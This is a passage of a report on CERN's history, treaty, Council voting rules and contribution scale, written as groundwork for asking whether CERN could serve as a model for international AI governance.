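# CERN's governance, why it has lasted, and whether it is a model for AI

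## What CERN is

CERN is a particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, just outside Geneva. Twelve European governments signed the treaty that created it, the CERN Convention, in 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. Its official name is the European Organization for Nuclear Research, but the initials come from an older French name, Conseil Européen pour la Recherche Nucléaire. "Nuclear" is now a little misleading, since most of the work concerns particles much smaller than an atomic nucleus. In 2026 CERN has 25 Member States, which are countries that have joined the Convention, pay a full contribution and vote. Physicists used its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), to find the Higgs boson in 2012.

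### What the machines do

An accelerator pushes charged particles, such as protons or electrons, to nearly the speed of light. Electric fields supply the push, and magnets bend and focus the beam, as CERN's *What is an accelerator?* explains. Physicists then send the beam into a fixed target or a second beam. Part of the collision's energy turns into new particles, and the energy available limits how heavy they can be. Most of the heavy ones break up almost at once. Physicists use layered instruments called detectors to record the lighter particles left behind, and from these they work out what the collision produced.

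A collider is an accelerator in which two beams meet head-on. The energies of the colliding particles add up, which is a large gain over hitting a stationary target, where much of the incoming particle's energy goes into the forward motion of the debris. Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, a GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a TeV is a thousand GeV.

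Most of CERN's machines are rings, so particles pass the same accelerating equipment repeatedly and gain a little energy each time. The more energy a proton has, the harder it is for magnets to bend its path around the ring. Near the speed of light, the highest energy a ring can hold is roughly proportional to the strength of its magnets multiplied by its radius. The Super Proton Synchrotron of 1976 is eleven times as long as the Proton Synchrotron of 1959, and Hübner, in *Fifty years of research at CERN, from past to future*, puts the gain in magnetic field from its newer magnet layout at about 50 per cent. Together, these changes imply an increase in top energy by a factor of about 16.5, close to the actual factor of 16, from 28 GeV to 450 GeV.

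A physicist who wants more energy needs stronger magnets or a longer tunnel, and usually both. In the 1950s a single European country could still build a respectable accelerator. Britain, already a member of CERN, began its own 7 GeV machine in 1957, with a quarter of the energy of the ring then under construction in Geneva. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science* puts the LHC's construction cost at $4.75 billion and judges that even the United States was unlikely to have paid for such a machine alone. The country had already abandoned a larger collider of its own a fifth of the way through. That judgment is more about willingness than ability. Germany or France could presumably have found the money over fifteen years if it had wanted a collider more than other things, but no European country has built a machine on that scale by itself.

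Several countries cannot replace one large ring by each building a smaller one at home. Two rings of half the energy cannot produce the heaviest particles that one full-energy ring can, however long they run. One large ring can also serve many groups at once. The LHC's beams, for example, collide inside four large detectors during the same run.

### Why everything is in one place

A shared site also lets CERN use older accelerators to feed newer ones, an advantage that has grown with time. Protons reach the LHC's full energy through a chain of five machines. A linear accelerator brings hydrogen ions to 0.16 GeV. A small ring called the Booster strips them down to protons and takes these to 2 GeV. The Proton Synchrotron, which has been running since 1959, takes them to 26 GeV, the Super Proton Synchrotron to 450 GeV, and the LHC to 6.8 TeV, so the two beams collide with a combined energy of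 13.6 TeV.

CERN's existing chain of accelerators has made it expensive to build new ones anywhere else. When CERN's members planned the Super Proton Synchrotron in the 1960s, they intended to build it at a new site elsewhere in Europe. According to Hübner, they had 22 offers and could not agree on one. They settled on a site next to the existing Proton Synchrotron because it could serve as the new ring's injector, the machine that brings particles part of the way up to speed. CERN later saved money in a similar way by putting the LHC in the tunnel it had dug for the previous collider.

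CERN and Hübner between them give the following dates and sizes for the main machines.

| Machine | Start | Length of ring | Top energy | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrocyclotron | 1957 | compact machine | 0.6 GeV | Closed in 1990 |
| Proton Synchrotron (PS) | 1959 | 628 m | 28 GeV | Still running; feeds the SPS |
| Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR) | 1971 | two rings of 943 m | 31 GeV per beam | Took protons from the PS; physics ended in 1983 |
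| Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) | 1976 | 6.9 km | 450 GeV | Still running; feeds the LHC |
| Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP) | 1989 | 27 km | 209 GeV per collision | Took particles from the PS and SPS; closed in 2000 |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | 2008 | 27 km, in LEP's tunnel | 6.8 TeV per beam | Stopped in June 2026 for an upgrade |

According to CERN, the ISR was the world's first collider for hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons. With it, CERN began to move from fixed targets to colliding beams.

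CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 after nearly 18 years. *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the rebuilt machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, is due in 2030 with up to ten times the luminosity (roughly, the rate of collisions). Gaps of this length are normal. CERN's physicists were already thinking about the LHC in 1984, five years before LEP started and twenty-four years before the LHC did. Funders of such a machine have to keep paying through several changes of government.

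### An organisation that belongs to governments

CERN is legally an intergovernmental organisation, like the World Health Organization. States create such a body by treaty and are its members, and it does not belong to any one state's legal system. CERN tells suppliers in its standard contract terms that it has privileges and immunities in its Member States. It also levies an internal tax on its staff's salaries. The highest authority is the Council, in which each Member State has one vote. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, the Council appoints a Director-General (Mark Thomson in 2026), who manages the laboratory.

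CERN differs from a national laboratory such as Brookhaven, near New York, which was its main rival in the early 1960s. Brookhaven depends on the United States government, which can expand or close it in an ordinary budget. No single government can do this to CERN, although any member government can leave. CERN also differs from a company, which has owners who expect a return and may keep its findings to itself. CERN's members receive no dividend, and the Convention obliges CERN to make its results generally available.

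CERN is separate from the European Union. It has its own treaty, which is older than the Union, whereas an EU agency exists under legislation that the Union's institutions can amend or repeal. CERN also has its own list of members. Five of the 25 (Israel, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) are outside the EU, seven EU countries are not full members of CERN, and the Union itself is only an observer. According to the accounts in CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), Member States' regular contributions made up 1,227.5 million Swiss francs of a total revenue of 1,438.3 million, about 85 per cent. The EU contributed 10.1 million, less than one per cent.

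CERN's membership has roughly doubled since its founding. CERN's *Our Member States* lists the founders as Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. All are still members except Yugoslavia, which left in 1961. Austria joined in 1959 and Spain in 1961, though Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Portugal joined in 1985, followed by Finland. The former Eastern bloc countries Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined in 1991 and 1992, and Bulgaria in 1999. Israel joined in 2014, and the newest members are Romania, Serbia, Estonia and, in 2025, Slovenia.

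Eleven more countries, among them India, Brazil, Türkiye and Ukraine, are Associate Member States, which pay reduced contributions and have limited rights. The Council introduced this status in 2010, as the CERN Courier notes. The United States and Japan have observer status for the LHC but are neither members nor associates.

### Staff, users and collaborations

Most of the people who do physics at CERN do not work for CERN. At the end of 2025, CERN had the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff on its budget, 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 users, who are visiting researchers employed by universities or other institutes. CERN's own employees mostly design, build and run the machines and the site. The users come for the data, from institutes in more than 80 countries by CERN's count.

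CERN (2008) set out the terms of these visits in its general conditions for experiments. A visiting researcher stays on the payroll of the home institute, which must also arrange insurance, but is under the authority of the Director-General while on site. Institutes keep ownership of the equipment they bring and must remove it when CERN asks for the space back. CERN provides the beam, floor space, office space, cranes and cooling water, normally free of charge. Home institutes are still responsible for ensuring that their people have the right training and are medically fit for the work (CERN, 2026).

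Many of CERN's users come from institutes outside its Member States. Of the users registered at the end of 2024, 7,704, a little over three-fifths, were at institutes in Member States (CERN, 2025). The United States is not a Member State, but its institutes had the largest national group, with 2,101 users, ahead of Italy with 1,657 and Germany with 1,260.

The hardware is split in a similar way. CERN builds the accelerators, while groups of institutes called collaborations build the detectors, run the experiments and publish the results. An accelerator is of limited use without detectors and people to run them. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started six months before its counterpart at Brookhaven, but Hübner recounts that in 1960 CERN could not exploit the lead because it was short of detectors and experienced physicists.

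Wells (2022), in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*, describes how an experiment now comes about. Physicists who want to make some measurement form a provisional group and propose a detector. A committee of independent experts reviews the proposal. CERN's Research Board, under the Director-General, then considers the finances and the demands on CERN's own departments before approving or rejecting the experiment. The Council has the final say when it approves CERN's medium-term plan. The institutes, or the national agencies that fund them, sign a memorandum of understanding with CERN that sets out what each will deliver.

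The institutes contribute mostly equipment. Different groups of institutes build different parts of the detector, and a common fund pays for things that nobody would supply alone, such as the structure that holds the detector in place. After construction, the institutes share the running costs according to how many authors with doctorates each has on the collaboration's papers. Experiments at CERN in the 1960s involved about ten people. In 2022 ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the LHC, had more than 3,000 members each, ALICE about 2,000 and LHCb more than 1,400. The ATLAS detector is 44 metres long and weighs 7,000 tonnes.

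CERN joins these collaborations as one institute among many and pays a minority share. Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost*, citing CERN's 2009 guide to the LHC, puts that share at 14 per cent of the materials budget for ATLAS, 16 per cent for ALICE, and around 20 per cent for CMS and LHCb. CERN's accounts therefore leave out a good part of what the physics costs. Wells points out that even the agreed value of a detector understates its cost, because it counts purchased components and outside labour but not the work of the institutes' own people.

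The arrangement also affects where governments spend their money. A contribution to CERN's budget goes into a shared fund in Geneva, while money for a detector can be spent largely at home. According to CERN's *Funding*, most American funding for the LHC programme supports American scientists and institutions. This presumably makes detectors easier to defend in a national budget than accelerators. The arrangement also lets countries that never joined the Convention take part.

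Governments have kept this arrangement going for more than seventy years, although the machines have become much more expensive and the members have often had other uses for the money. This report is about why it has lasted and whether governments could copy it for artificial intelligence, as various proposals for a "CERN for AI" suggest. The second question depends on the first, because a copy would need the features that kept CERN together, and it is not obvious which ones those are.

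## How twelve governments came to found CERN, 1949–1954

CERN went from a speech to a treaty in force in less than five years. The physicist Lew Kowarski took part from the early private talks onward and later directed one of the planning groups. His *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) traces the laboratory to two groups with different aims. Scientists wanted larger equipment than Europe had, and statesmen wanted a joint project that would give European unity a visible result. The scientists had felt the gap since 1947, when a new type of accelerator in California began to produce discoveries. By about 1950, no single European country had shown itself willing to pay to keep up.

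Physicists and diplomats came together more or less by accident. After the war, governments hastily sent physicists as experts to a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy. The physicists worked with diplomats there every day and soon saw that they could use what they were learning for their own purposes. The French physicist Pierre Auger, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers and the French diplomat François de Rose were among the first to privately discuss an intergovernmental laboratory.

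### From Lausanne to Florence

The first public proposal came in December 1949, at the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, who ran France's atomic energy commission and was a leader of the movement for European union, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. De Broglie proposed a laboratory outside and above the participating nations, with more money than any national laboratory could have. He cited as a precedent the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, which had worked this way for decades in one narrow field. He thought science was a good place to start because material and national interests mattered less there.

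Dautry specified nuclear physics, while de Broglie did not choose a field. Dautry told the conference that no single country could find the resources to bring Europe up to American standards in atomic research, according to a press report reproduced in Today in Science History's *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*.

The American physicist Isidor Rabi took the next step in June 1950, as a US delegate to a conference in Florence of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. His resolution authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories in fields where one country's effort was "insufficient for the task". The resolution didn't mention Europe or physics, but the New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that Rabi wanted a nuclear physics laboratory in Western Europe, with a cyclotron.

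Europeans cared about the speech mainly because Rabi was American. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004), the fullest account of his part, explains that European physicists and governments took the speech as a sign that Washington would not obstruct a European laboratory in a field it had surrounded with secrecy.

### Accelerators and no reactor

In 1950 most people did not distinguish particle physics from atomic energy. Governments were ready to fund anything atomic, but they also tended to keep such work secret and do it alone. According to Kowarski, the founders needed a field close enough to nuclear energy for its successes to help national programmes, but far enough from uranium fission to escape the restrictions on it. High-energy physics, done with accelerators, met both conditions. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of the laboratory, adds that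 CERN benefited from public enthusiasm for nuclear energy, although its founders never intended it to work on the subject.

This outcome was not settled in advance. In the spring of 1950, a group of French physicists proposed a Western European laboratory with both an accelerator and a reactor. Brookhaven, the American laboratory that Rabi had helped found for nine universities, had both. Rabi left the reactor out, although he liked to say that CERN was Brookhaven with governments in place of universities.

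Rabi later explained that nuclear energy "smelled very much of the military on the one side" and of commerce on the other, and would have filled the laboratory with rivalry. Each government would also have wanted to protect its own dealings with the United States over nuclear technology. Krige, in *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*, thinks Rabi had another reason. Rabi wanted West Germany to join, but Allied occupation law kept German scientists away from reactors, so a laboratory with a reactor would have excluded them.

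The two explanations are compatible. Commercial and military rivalry would have made it hard for any group of European states to agree on a shared reactor, and the occupation laws ruled one out for a group that included Germany. An accelerator avoided both problems and was expensive enough that a state would need partners to build one.

### Planning ahead of the governments

Auger was by then UNESCO's director of natural sciences. The Florence resolution gave him authority to act but no budget for a detailed study. In December 1950 the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont chaired a meeting in Geneva at which the Italian government pledged money. France and Belgium soon did the same, bringing the total to about $10,000. The participants at the meeting also called explicitly for a large accelerator.

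Auger then picked physicists in a personal capacity and had them report to him, an approach Kowarski calls deliberately unorthodox. In other attempts to found a scientific organisation, governments had begun by appointing official experts, who negotiated as their representatives. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi helped Auger choose people who could speak for opinion in their own countries. The physicists first met in May 1951, with eight countries represented, and had been arguing about aims and methods for months before anyone sent governments a formal invitation. When government delegates met in Paris that December, they had a reasoned plan to consider.

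The consultants wanted an accelerator at least as good as any in the world, and a smaller machine of a known type so that Europeans could start experiments while the large one was being built. They proposed to begin with a provisional body that would only do planning. It would last 12 to 18 months and cost $200,000 to $250,000. Members would receive all the plans and drawings free, so even a government that doubted the laboratory would be built could expect something in return for its contribution.

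### One new laboratory or several old ones

Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist in Europe, and his allies wanted instead to build on existing centres, above all his own institute in Copenhagen. Rasmussen, in *Det danske engagement i CERN 1950-70*, a thesis on Denmark's part in CERN, presents the dispute as one between people and machines. Time magazine reported from a UNESCO meeting in Paris that Britain had offered the use of its new accelerator at Liverpool and that Denmark would open Copenhagen's facilities. Under this plan, physicists could have started work at once, and governments would have paid much less.

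However, the highest energies required a single large machine, which existing centres could not provide. Kowarski also thought that a new site would show that the laboratory belonged to all its members. He believed that people work harder for a huge machine than for "international togetherness", and that Auger's insistence on the largest possible size won the project many of its supporters. Kowarski was on the winning side, so he may judge the argument too favourably, but the large machine does seem to have kept the physicists interested through several years of committee work.

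Delegates meeting in Geneva on 15 February 1952 agreed to set up a provisional council for 18 months. The agreement took effect once five states had joined and pledged $100,000 between them. Nine countries signed that day, and Belgium and Norway had followed by early May. West Germany promised $35,000 and Norway at most $5,000. Denmark gave no money but let the council use Bohr's institute. Kowarski attributes the speed of ratification, which took less than three months, to the low cost.

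The provisional council made Amaldi its Secretary General and created four study groups: one for each of the two planned machines, one for the site and administration, and one for theory. Bohr ran the theory group from Copenhagen, where it stayed until 1957. Rasmussen regards this as a good result for Denmark, a small country that had lost the main argument.

The plans for the large machine soon grew. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven invented strong focusing, an arrangement of magnets that squeezes the beam into a much narrower tube, so smaller magnets can steer it. The European designers had been aiming for 10 GeV or a little more, but that October, by CERN's account, the council decided on 25 to 30 GeV. The 1953 Convention still committed members only to a machine "above" 10 GeV, which left the engineers room to build a less powerful one if strong focusing failed. The Americans helped with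 the design even though they were about to build a similar machine themselves.

### Why Geneva

Four places applied to host the laboratory: Copenhagen, Geneva, Arnhem in the Netherlands and Longjumeau near Paris. Kowarski's group sent all four the same questionnaire and compared the answers. The council chose Geneva at a session in Amsterdam in October 1952 and left theoretical work in Copenhagen until the new site was ready.

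CERN later listed being based in a small, neutral country among its founding principles, arguing that the national interest would eventually have prevailed in a formerly warring nation. This argument was presumably stronger against the site near Paris than against the other two rejected sites, because France was going to be one of the two largest contributors and a laboratory near Paris could easily have come to be seen as French.

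The Swiss site faced local opposition, and voters in the canton of Geneva had a say. The authorities had to explain what an organisation for "nuclear research" would be doing next to the city. Albert Picot, the cantonal councillor for education, had supported the scheme from the beginning, and he and a colleague worked to prepare the canton for the laboratory's arrival. The canton held a referendum at about the time governments signed the Convention, and over 70 per cent voted in favour.

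Because of Switzerland's position, the conference that adopted the Convention also recommended that the host country keep the right to take any appropriate security measures in an international emergency in Europe.

### Britain's hesitation

Britain was not among the signatories in 1952. Krige considers it the only European country that could hope to build a leading accelerator alone, so it had the least need of partners. It also had working machines and good engineers. In October 1952 the government told Parliament that it was in full sympathy with the council's aims, but had not "deemed it necessary" to become a formal member and had not decided whether to join any eventual laboratory (Hansard, 1952).

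In practice, Britain was already partly involved. It sent observers and paid a contribution that it called a gift. Its atomic research centre at Harwell also did work for CERN between 1951 and 1953, which is the subject of a chapter in Lawson's *Early British Synchrotrons, an Informal History* (1997). According to Kowarski, the difference between an observer and a provisional member was never very noticeable.

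After Amaldi visited London in December 1952, the British government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research began to take a more active interest. In January 1953 its head, Sir Ben Lockspeiser, took a leading part in the council's discussion of the draft Convention and of how to divide the cost. By April he was chairing the working group on finance, and on 1 July he signed the Convention for Britain.

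While the council was only planning, Britain could follow everything as an observer at very little cost. The timing suggests that the government acted because the members had begun to write permanent rules and divide the costs, and a country that stayed outside would have had to accept their terms later. The planned accelerator had also become much more ambitious during 1952, and one of 25 to 30 GeV would have been a very large commitment for Britain alone.

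### The rule for entry into force

Twelve governments signed the Convention: the eleven from 1952 and Britain. The original text, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), would enter into force once seven states had ratified it, provided that they included Switzerland and together carried at least 75 per cent of the contributions.

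Under the first table of contributions, Britain and France were each to pay 23.84 per cent, West Germany 17.70 and Italy 10.20, a total of 75.58 per cent. Those four and Switzerland could therefore have started CERN by themselves if there had been no minimum of seven states. Without the 75 per cent requirement, seven of the smaller countries could have started it with less than a quarter of the money, and would then have been bound to build machines they could not afford. The condition about Switzerland meant that CERN could not exist until its host had accepted the treaty.

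The threshold also gave the largest contributors much influence. If either Britain or France had failed to ratify, every other signatory except Greece would have had to ratify for the threshold to be met. Both had good reason to like the threshold, since it meant that neither would have to pay for a laboratory that most of the other large countries had abandoned.

To help keep the poorest members, Greece and Yugoslavia, in the organisation, eight states offered to pay up to about two-thirds of what the two owed until the end of 1956. Yugoslavia was the only communist country to join. The organisers had invited all of UNESCO's European members to the 1951 conference, but those in Eastern Europe did not reply.

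Ratification took fifteen months, and the council did not wait for it. It moved the designers of the large machine to Geneva in October 1953, and excavation of the site began on 17 May 1954, before the organisation legally existed. By September CERN had a staff of 120, many of whom had left secure jobs on only a moral commitment. It had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3 per cent of the 130 million that the planners expected to need over seven years. The members would have lost this modest sum if ratification had failed, but the early start gained them years of work. The Convention came into force on 29 September 1954, and Amaldi was solely responsible for everything CERN owned until the new Council met eight days later.

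### What the founders wanted

Kowarski's two motives, scientific need and the desire for European unity, are a reasonable place to start. Four historians from four countries have since covered the same subject in the official history of CERN, with money from national science foundations. Armin Hermann, one of the four, explains how the history was written and funded in *Arguments pro and contra the European laboratory in the participating countries* (2010).

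Europeans wanted better machines partly because they were losing scientists to the United States. According to CERN, de Rose was still saying in 2004 that shared accelerators could help stop this loss. Europeans had to share the machines because of the cost, since a government worried only about emigration could have spent the money on its own universities.

The desire for unity was sincere, but it had limits among the physicists. West Germany was the third-largest contributor, yet none of the first division leaders was German. When the physicist Werner Heisenberg complained, CERN officials told him that the German candidates had not been among the best. He did not believe them. Krige, drawing on Hermann's research, cites CERN's first Director-General, Felix Bloch, as saying that he could hardly support a German as head of administration and finance without being entirely sure of the man's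 political past. Reconciliation with Germany was mainly a government policy, and many scientists went along with it because they wanted the laboratory.

Krige, who was also one of the four official historians, argues that CERN served American foreign policy as well. Rabi spoke in Florence with the State Department's authorisation, a month after France had proposed putting French and German coal and steel under common control. A shared laboratory would revive German physics while confining it to non-military work, in line with the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. The United States would also benefit from open research in Europe while many of its own physicists were returning to weapons work on the hydrogen bomb. Krige also suggests that American scientists could use the laboratory to learn informally what their foreign colleagues could do.

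Herwig Schopper, a former Director-General of CERN, objected in *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005) that this account gave Rabi too much credit. He pointed out that European physicists and de Rougemont's circle had been working on the idea before Florence, and that Rabi withdrew once UNESCO had passed his resolution. He added that Rabi saw CERN as a peaceful compensation for the atomic bomb. Krige replied under the same title in Physics Today that he was not trying to assign credit. He was arguing that Rabi had a foreign policy agenda, which included keeping a reactor out of CERN so that Germany could join.

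Schopper is right about the order of events, but his objection does not refute Krige's narrower claim. American backing helps explain why CERN had no reactor and included West Germany, neither of which Europeans had agreed on by early 1950. The suggestion about intelligence is weaker, because it rests on a State Department report about scientific exchange in general, written before Rabi's speech. American policy does little to explain why twelve governments paid for the laboratory. After Florence, Rabi asked the Marshall Plan's office in Paris to help fund it and received nothing.

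## How the Council votes and how the bill is divided

In 2026 Germany pays about 120 times as much towards CERN as Estonia does, but each has one vote in the Council. Most of the rules behind this are in Articles V to VII of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in the version in force since 1971. The founding governments had agreed each country's percentage of the cost only up to the end of 1956. After that, they needed a way to make decisions and split the cost that would still work as economies grew and countries joined or left.

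### One state, one vote

The Council consists of "not more than two delegates from each Member State". According to CERN, one represents the government's administration and the other the country's scientific interests. This pairing is a custom, and the Convention would allow a government to send two finance officials. It probably helps the physicists, because the two delegates have to agree on a single vote, so a ministry that wants to cut the budget must first argue about it with a scientist from its own country.

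The Council decides by a simple majority of the states voting, unless the Convention requires more. If all 25 members vote, that means 13. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. The Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) list the matters that need two-thirds of all Member States, or 17 of 25, to vote in favour. These include starting a new programme, appointing or dismissing the Director-General, fixing the scale of contributions, changing the staff rules and expelling a member that does not meet its obligations. Two matters, admitting a new Member State and amending the Convention, need the agreement of every member.

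Because countries sometimes abstain, two-thirds of those voting can be fewer than two-thirds of all members. If five abstain, fourteen of the other twenty can adopt a budget, but a new programme still needs seventeen votes. A government with doubts about a new accelerator can therefore help to stop it by abstaining.

When the Council approves a new programme, it must also define the programme, including its financial terms. Any later change to that definition again needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, so a bare majority cannot turn a modest project into an expensive one.

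### The Director-General and the staff

The Director-General usually serves for five years as CERN's chief executive and legal representative, and attends the Council without a vote. The position has limited formal power. The Council determines policy, adopts the budget and decides how many staff CERN needs, and 17 states can dismiss the Director-General at any time. The Council also appoints the directors and department heads, although Favre notes in *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* that it does so on the Director-General's proposal.

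The Director-General's influence comes mainly from preparing what the Council votes on. Favre, who worked in CERN's legal service, writes that the Director-General's functions include drafting proposals on all scientific, technical and administrative matters. The Director-General is also the Council's secretary. Under the Council's rules, a Member State that wants to put its own paper on the agenda must send a detailed written request a month ahead. It can propose amendments to someone else's paper only with the support of a second state. Governments can easily refuse or reshape what the laboratory proposes, but it is harder for them to draw up an alternative programme, and few ministries would have the engineers to do it.

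The Council elects its President for a year at a time, and for no more than three years in a row. The President is normally one of the delegates, but gives up that role while in office and must act impartially.

Article VI makes the responsibilities of CERN's staff "exclusively international in character" and forbids staff to seek or accept instructions from any government. Member States must not try to influence them. The Council's rules also bar CERN employees from serving as delegates or advisers. A German magnet engineer at CERN therefore works for the Council as a whole, and Germany's delegates cannot tell her which design to prefer.

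These rules on independence apply to the people who build and run the accelerators, which everyone has to share. They seem most needed there, because users who suspected the operators of favouring one country's experiments would have no other machine to go to. The rules do not cover visiting researchers, who are most of the physicists on the site. Those researchers are free to represent their home institutes, and do so openly in the experiments.

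### How the large payers protect themselves

Because members have equal votes, the small payers could in principle spend the large payers' money. In 2026, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, the 13 smallest payers, from Estonia up to Austria, pay 12.5 per cent of the contributions but are a majority of the Council. The 17 smallest, up to Belgium, pay 22.7 per cent and are two-thirds of all members. Under the Convention alone, those 17 could approve a new accelerator against the wishes of the eight countries that would pay for more than three-quarters of it.

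The members have dealt with this problem in the Finance Committee, which examines the budget and advises the Council on it. Every Member State has a seat and one vote there too, but on many matters the states in favour must also pay a minimum share of the contributions. CERN (2022) defines two such tests in the committee's terms of reference. The 51 per cent test requires the states in favour to pay at least 51 per cent of all contributions. For the most important decisions there is also a 70 per cent test, which requires them to pay at least 70 per cent of the contributions of the states present and counts abstentions as votes against.

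| Decision in the Finance Committee | States that must be in favour | Share of contributions they must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Award of a contract | Simple majority of those voting | No test |
| Annual report and accounts | Simple majority of those voting | 51% of the total |
| Scale of contributions | Two-thirds of all members | 51% of the total |
| Changes to the staff rules | Two-thirds of all members | 51% of the total |
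| Medium-term plan (five years) | Simple majority of those voting | 51% of the total and 70% of those present |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of those voting | 51% of the total and 70% of those present |
| Projects outside the medium-term plan | Two-thirds of all members | 51% of the total and 70% of those present |

If every country attends, those that together pay more than 30 per cent can defeat a proposal under the 70 per cent test. Germany and Italy can do this with 30.08 per cent, and Germany can also do it with either Britain or France. Britain and France together pay 28.04 per cent, so they would need a third country.

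Blocking a proposal under the 51 per cent test is much harder. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.48 per cent. If they voted against the scale of contributions and the other 22 members voted for it, it would pass with 51.52 per cent. If Slovakia, which pays 0.53 per cent, joined the three, it would fail.

These tests apply only in the Finance Committee. According to the cover page of CERN's annual report for 2025, the committee needed a simple majority and 51 per cent of contributions to recommend the report, while the Council needed only a simple majority to approve it. If the committee does not recommend a proposal that requires its support, the Council's rules forbid an immediate vote. The Council discusses the proposal and sends it back to the management to amend or to the committee to reconsider. If the committee withholds its support a second time, the Council may vote anyway,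 with one vote for each state regardless of its contribution.

Germany and Italy can therefore delay a budget and force members to reconsider it, but they have no legal veto. Their right to the tests is not permanent either, because the tests are not in the Convention. A Council resolution introduced a double majority before November 1999, when members were already asking how to interpret it, according to the catalogue entry for CERN's *Majorities and voting in the Finance Committee* (2000). The committees endorsed a further double-majority procedure in 2001 and 2002. The Council decides the Finance Committee's terms of reference by two-thirds of all members, so the 17 smallest payers could in theory vote to abolish the protection.

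The Council's other main adviser, the Scientific Policy Committee, has no national seats. Its members elect new colleagues for their scientific eminence, including some from outside the Member States, and the Council appoints them. The committee has no veto, but the Council normally hears from both committees before it approves a budget, so it gets the views of scientists who do not represent their governments as well as those of the governments that pay.

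### Why the Council looks for consensus

Seventeen small countries are very unlikely to vote together against the large ones, because the budget depends on the large countries' contributions. The Council can adopt a budget over Germany's objections, but the German parliament still has to provide a fifth of the money. A large member that kept losing such votes could pay late or leave, and the majority would then have to cover its share or build less. This matters more for an accelerator than for most things governments buy jointly, because a half-built accelerator is useless.

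Small countries can also block a new programme. The nine that pay least contribute 5.8 per cent of the money between them, but without their support only 16 votes remain, one too few to approve it. Since large and small contributors can each stop a proposal, neither group gains much by forcing a vote, and they may as well negotiate until nearly everyone is content.

CERN accordingly says the Council aims for a consensus as close as possible to unanimity, even though most decisions need only a simple majority. The rules of procedure also let the Council insist on consensus for major decisions, in order to "secure strong political support". They define consensus as general support without a vote or an objection from any member. The Council admits Associate Member States this way, for example, which gives each member a veto that the Convention does not require.

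CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Tenth Session of the Council* (2022) gives an example. Inflation and electricity prices had risen sharply, and the management wanted the members to pay extra. The President spoke to each of the 23 delegations before the December 2022 meeting, where their views on whether and when to pay more varied widely. The Council asked the management for more information instead of voting on the matter, and the same day it unanimously approved each of the points that nobody disputed. The members agreed on a sum the following June.

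This way of working is slow, and it presumably gives a stubborn member more influence than its vote or financial contribution would justify. The Council seems to accept these drawbacks. In December 2019 it set up a working group to review CERN's governance. Decision-making and voting in the Council came first on the group's list, according to CERN's *Mandat du Comité des Finances* (2022). The revised rules that followed in 2023 kept the votes equal and the Finance Committee's tests advisory.

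### How the scale works

Article VII divides the cost according to net national income at factor cost, which is what a country's residents earn in a year, minus the wear and tear on buildings and machinery, minus indirect taxes and plus subsidies. The Council must use the average of the three latest years for which statistics are available. The measure is a country's total income, not income per person, so Poland, which has about four times as many people as Switzerland, pays only slightly less.

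The Convention requires the Council to set the scale every three years, but the Council now does it annually. It approved the percentages for 2027 in June 2026, according to CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026).

CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) contains a full worked calculation for one year's scale. The "average" in it is an unusual one. For each country, CERN combined the incomes of 2007, 2008 and 2009 as follows:

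weighted income = −7/6 × (2007) + 2/6 × (2008) + 11/6 × (2009)

The weights add up to one, but the oldest year counts negatively. Fitting a straight line through the three years and extending it to 2011, when the countries would pay, gives the same weights. The formula is thus a simple forecast, which makes up for the delay in publishing statistics. Poland's income, for instance, rose from 833 billion złoty in 2007 to 984 billion in 2009. A plain average of the three years would have been 915 billion. The formula gave 1,141 billion, about a quarter more, because Poland's income was growing fast.

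CERN then converted each figure into Swiss francs at the average exchange rate for July to October 2010. Poland's came to 381.6 billion francs. The twenty members' incomes totalled 12,127.5 billion, so Poland's share was 3.15 per cent.

A forecast of this kind exaggerates short-term swings. Swiss income dipped in 2008 and rose by 13 per cent in 2009, which probably explains much of the increase in Switzerland's share from 2.41 per cent in 2010 to 3.79 per cent in 2011.

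The table compares the shares of the largest payers in 2026 with those that CERN gives for 2010.

| Member State | Share in 2010 | Million francs in 2010 | Share in 2026 | Million francs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.30% | 225.8 | 20.44% | 251.9 |
| United Kingdom | 14.64% | 162.8 | 15.07% | 185.7 |
| France | 15.63% | 173.8 | 12.96% | 159.7 |
| Italy | 11.64% | 129.4 | 9.64% | 118.8 |
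| Spain | 8.89% | 98.9 | 7.01% | 86.4 |
| Netherlands | 4.55% | 50.6 | 5.06% | 62.3 |
| Switzerland | 2.41% | 26.9 | 3.77% | 46.5 |
| Poland | 2.66% | 29.6 | 3.31% | 40.8 |
| All others | 19.28% (12 states) | 214.4 | 22.72% (17 states) | 280.0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,112.2 | 100% | 1,232.1 |

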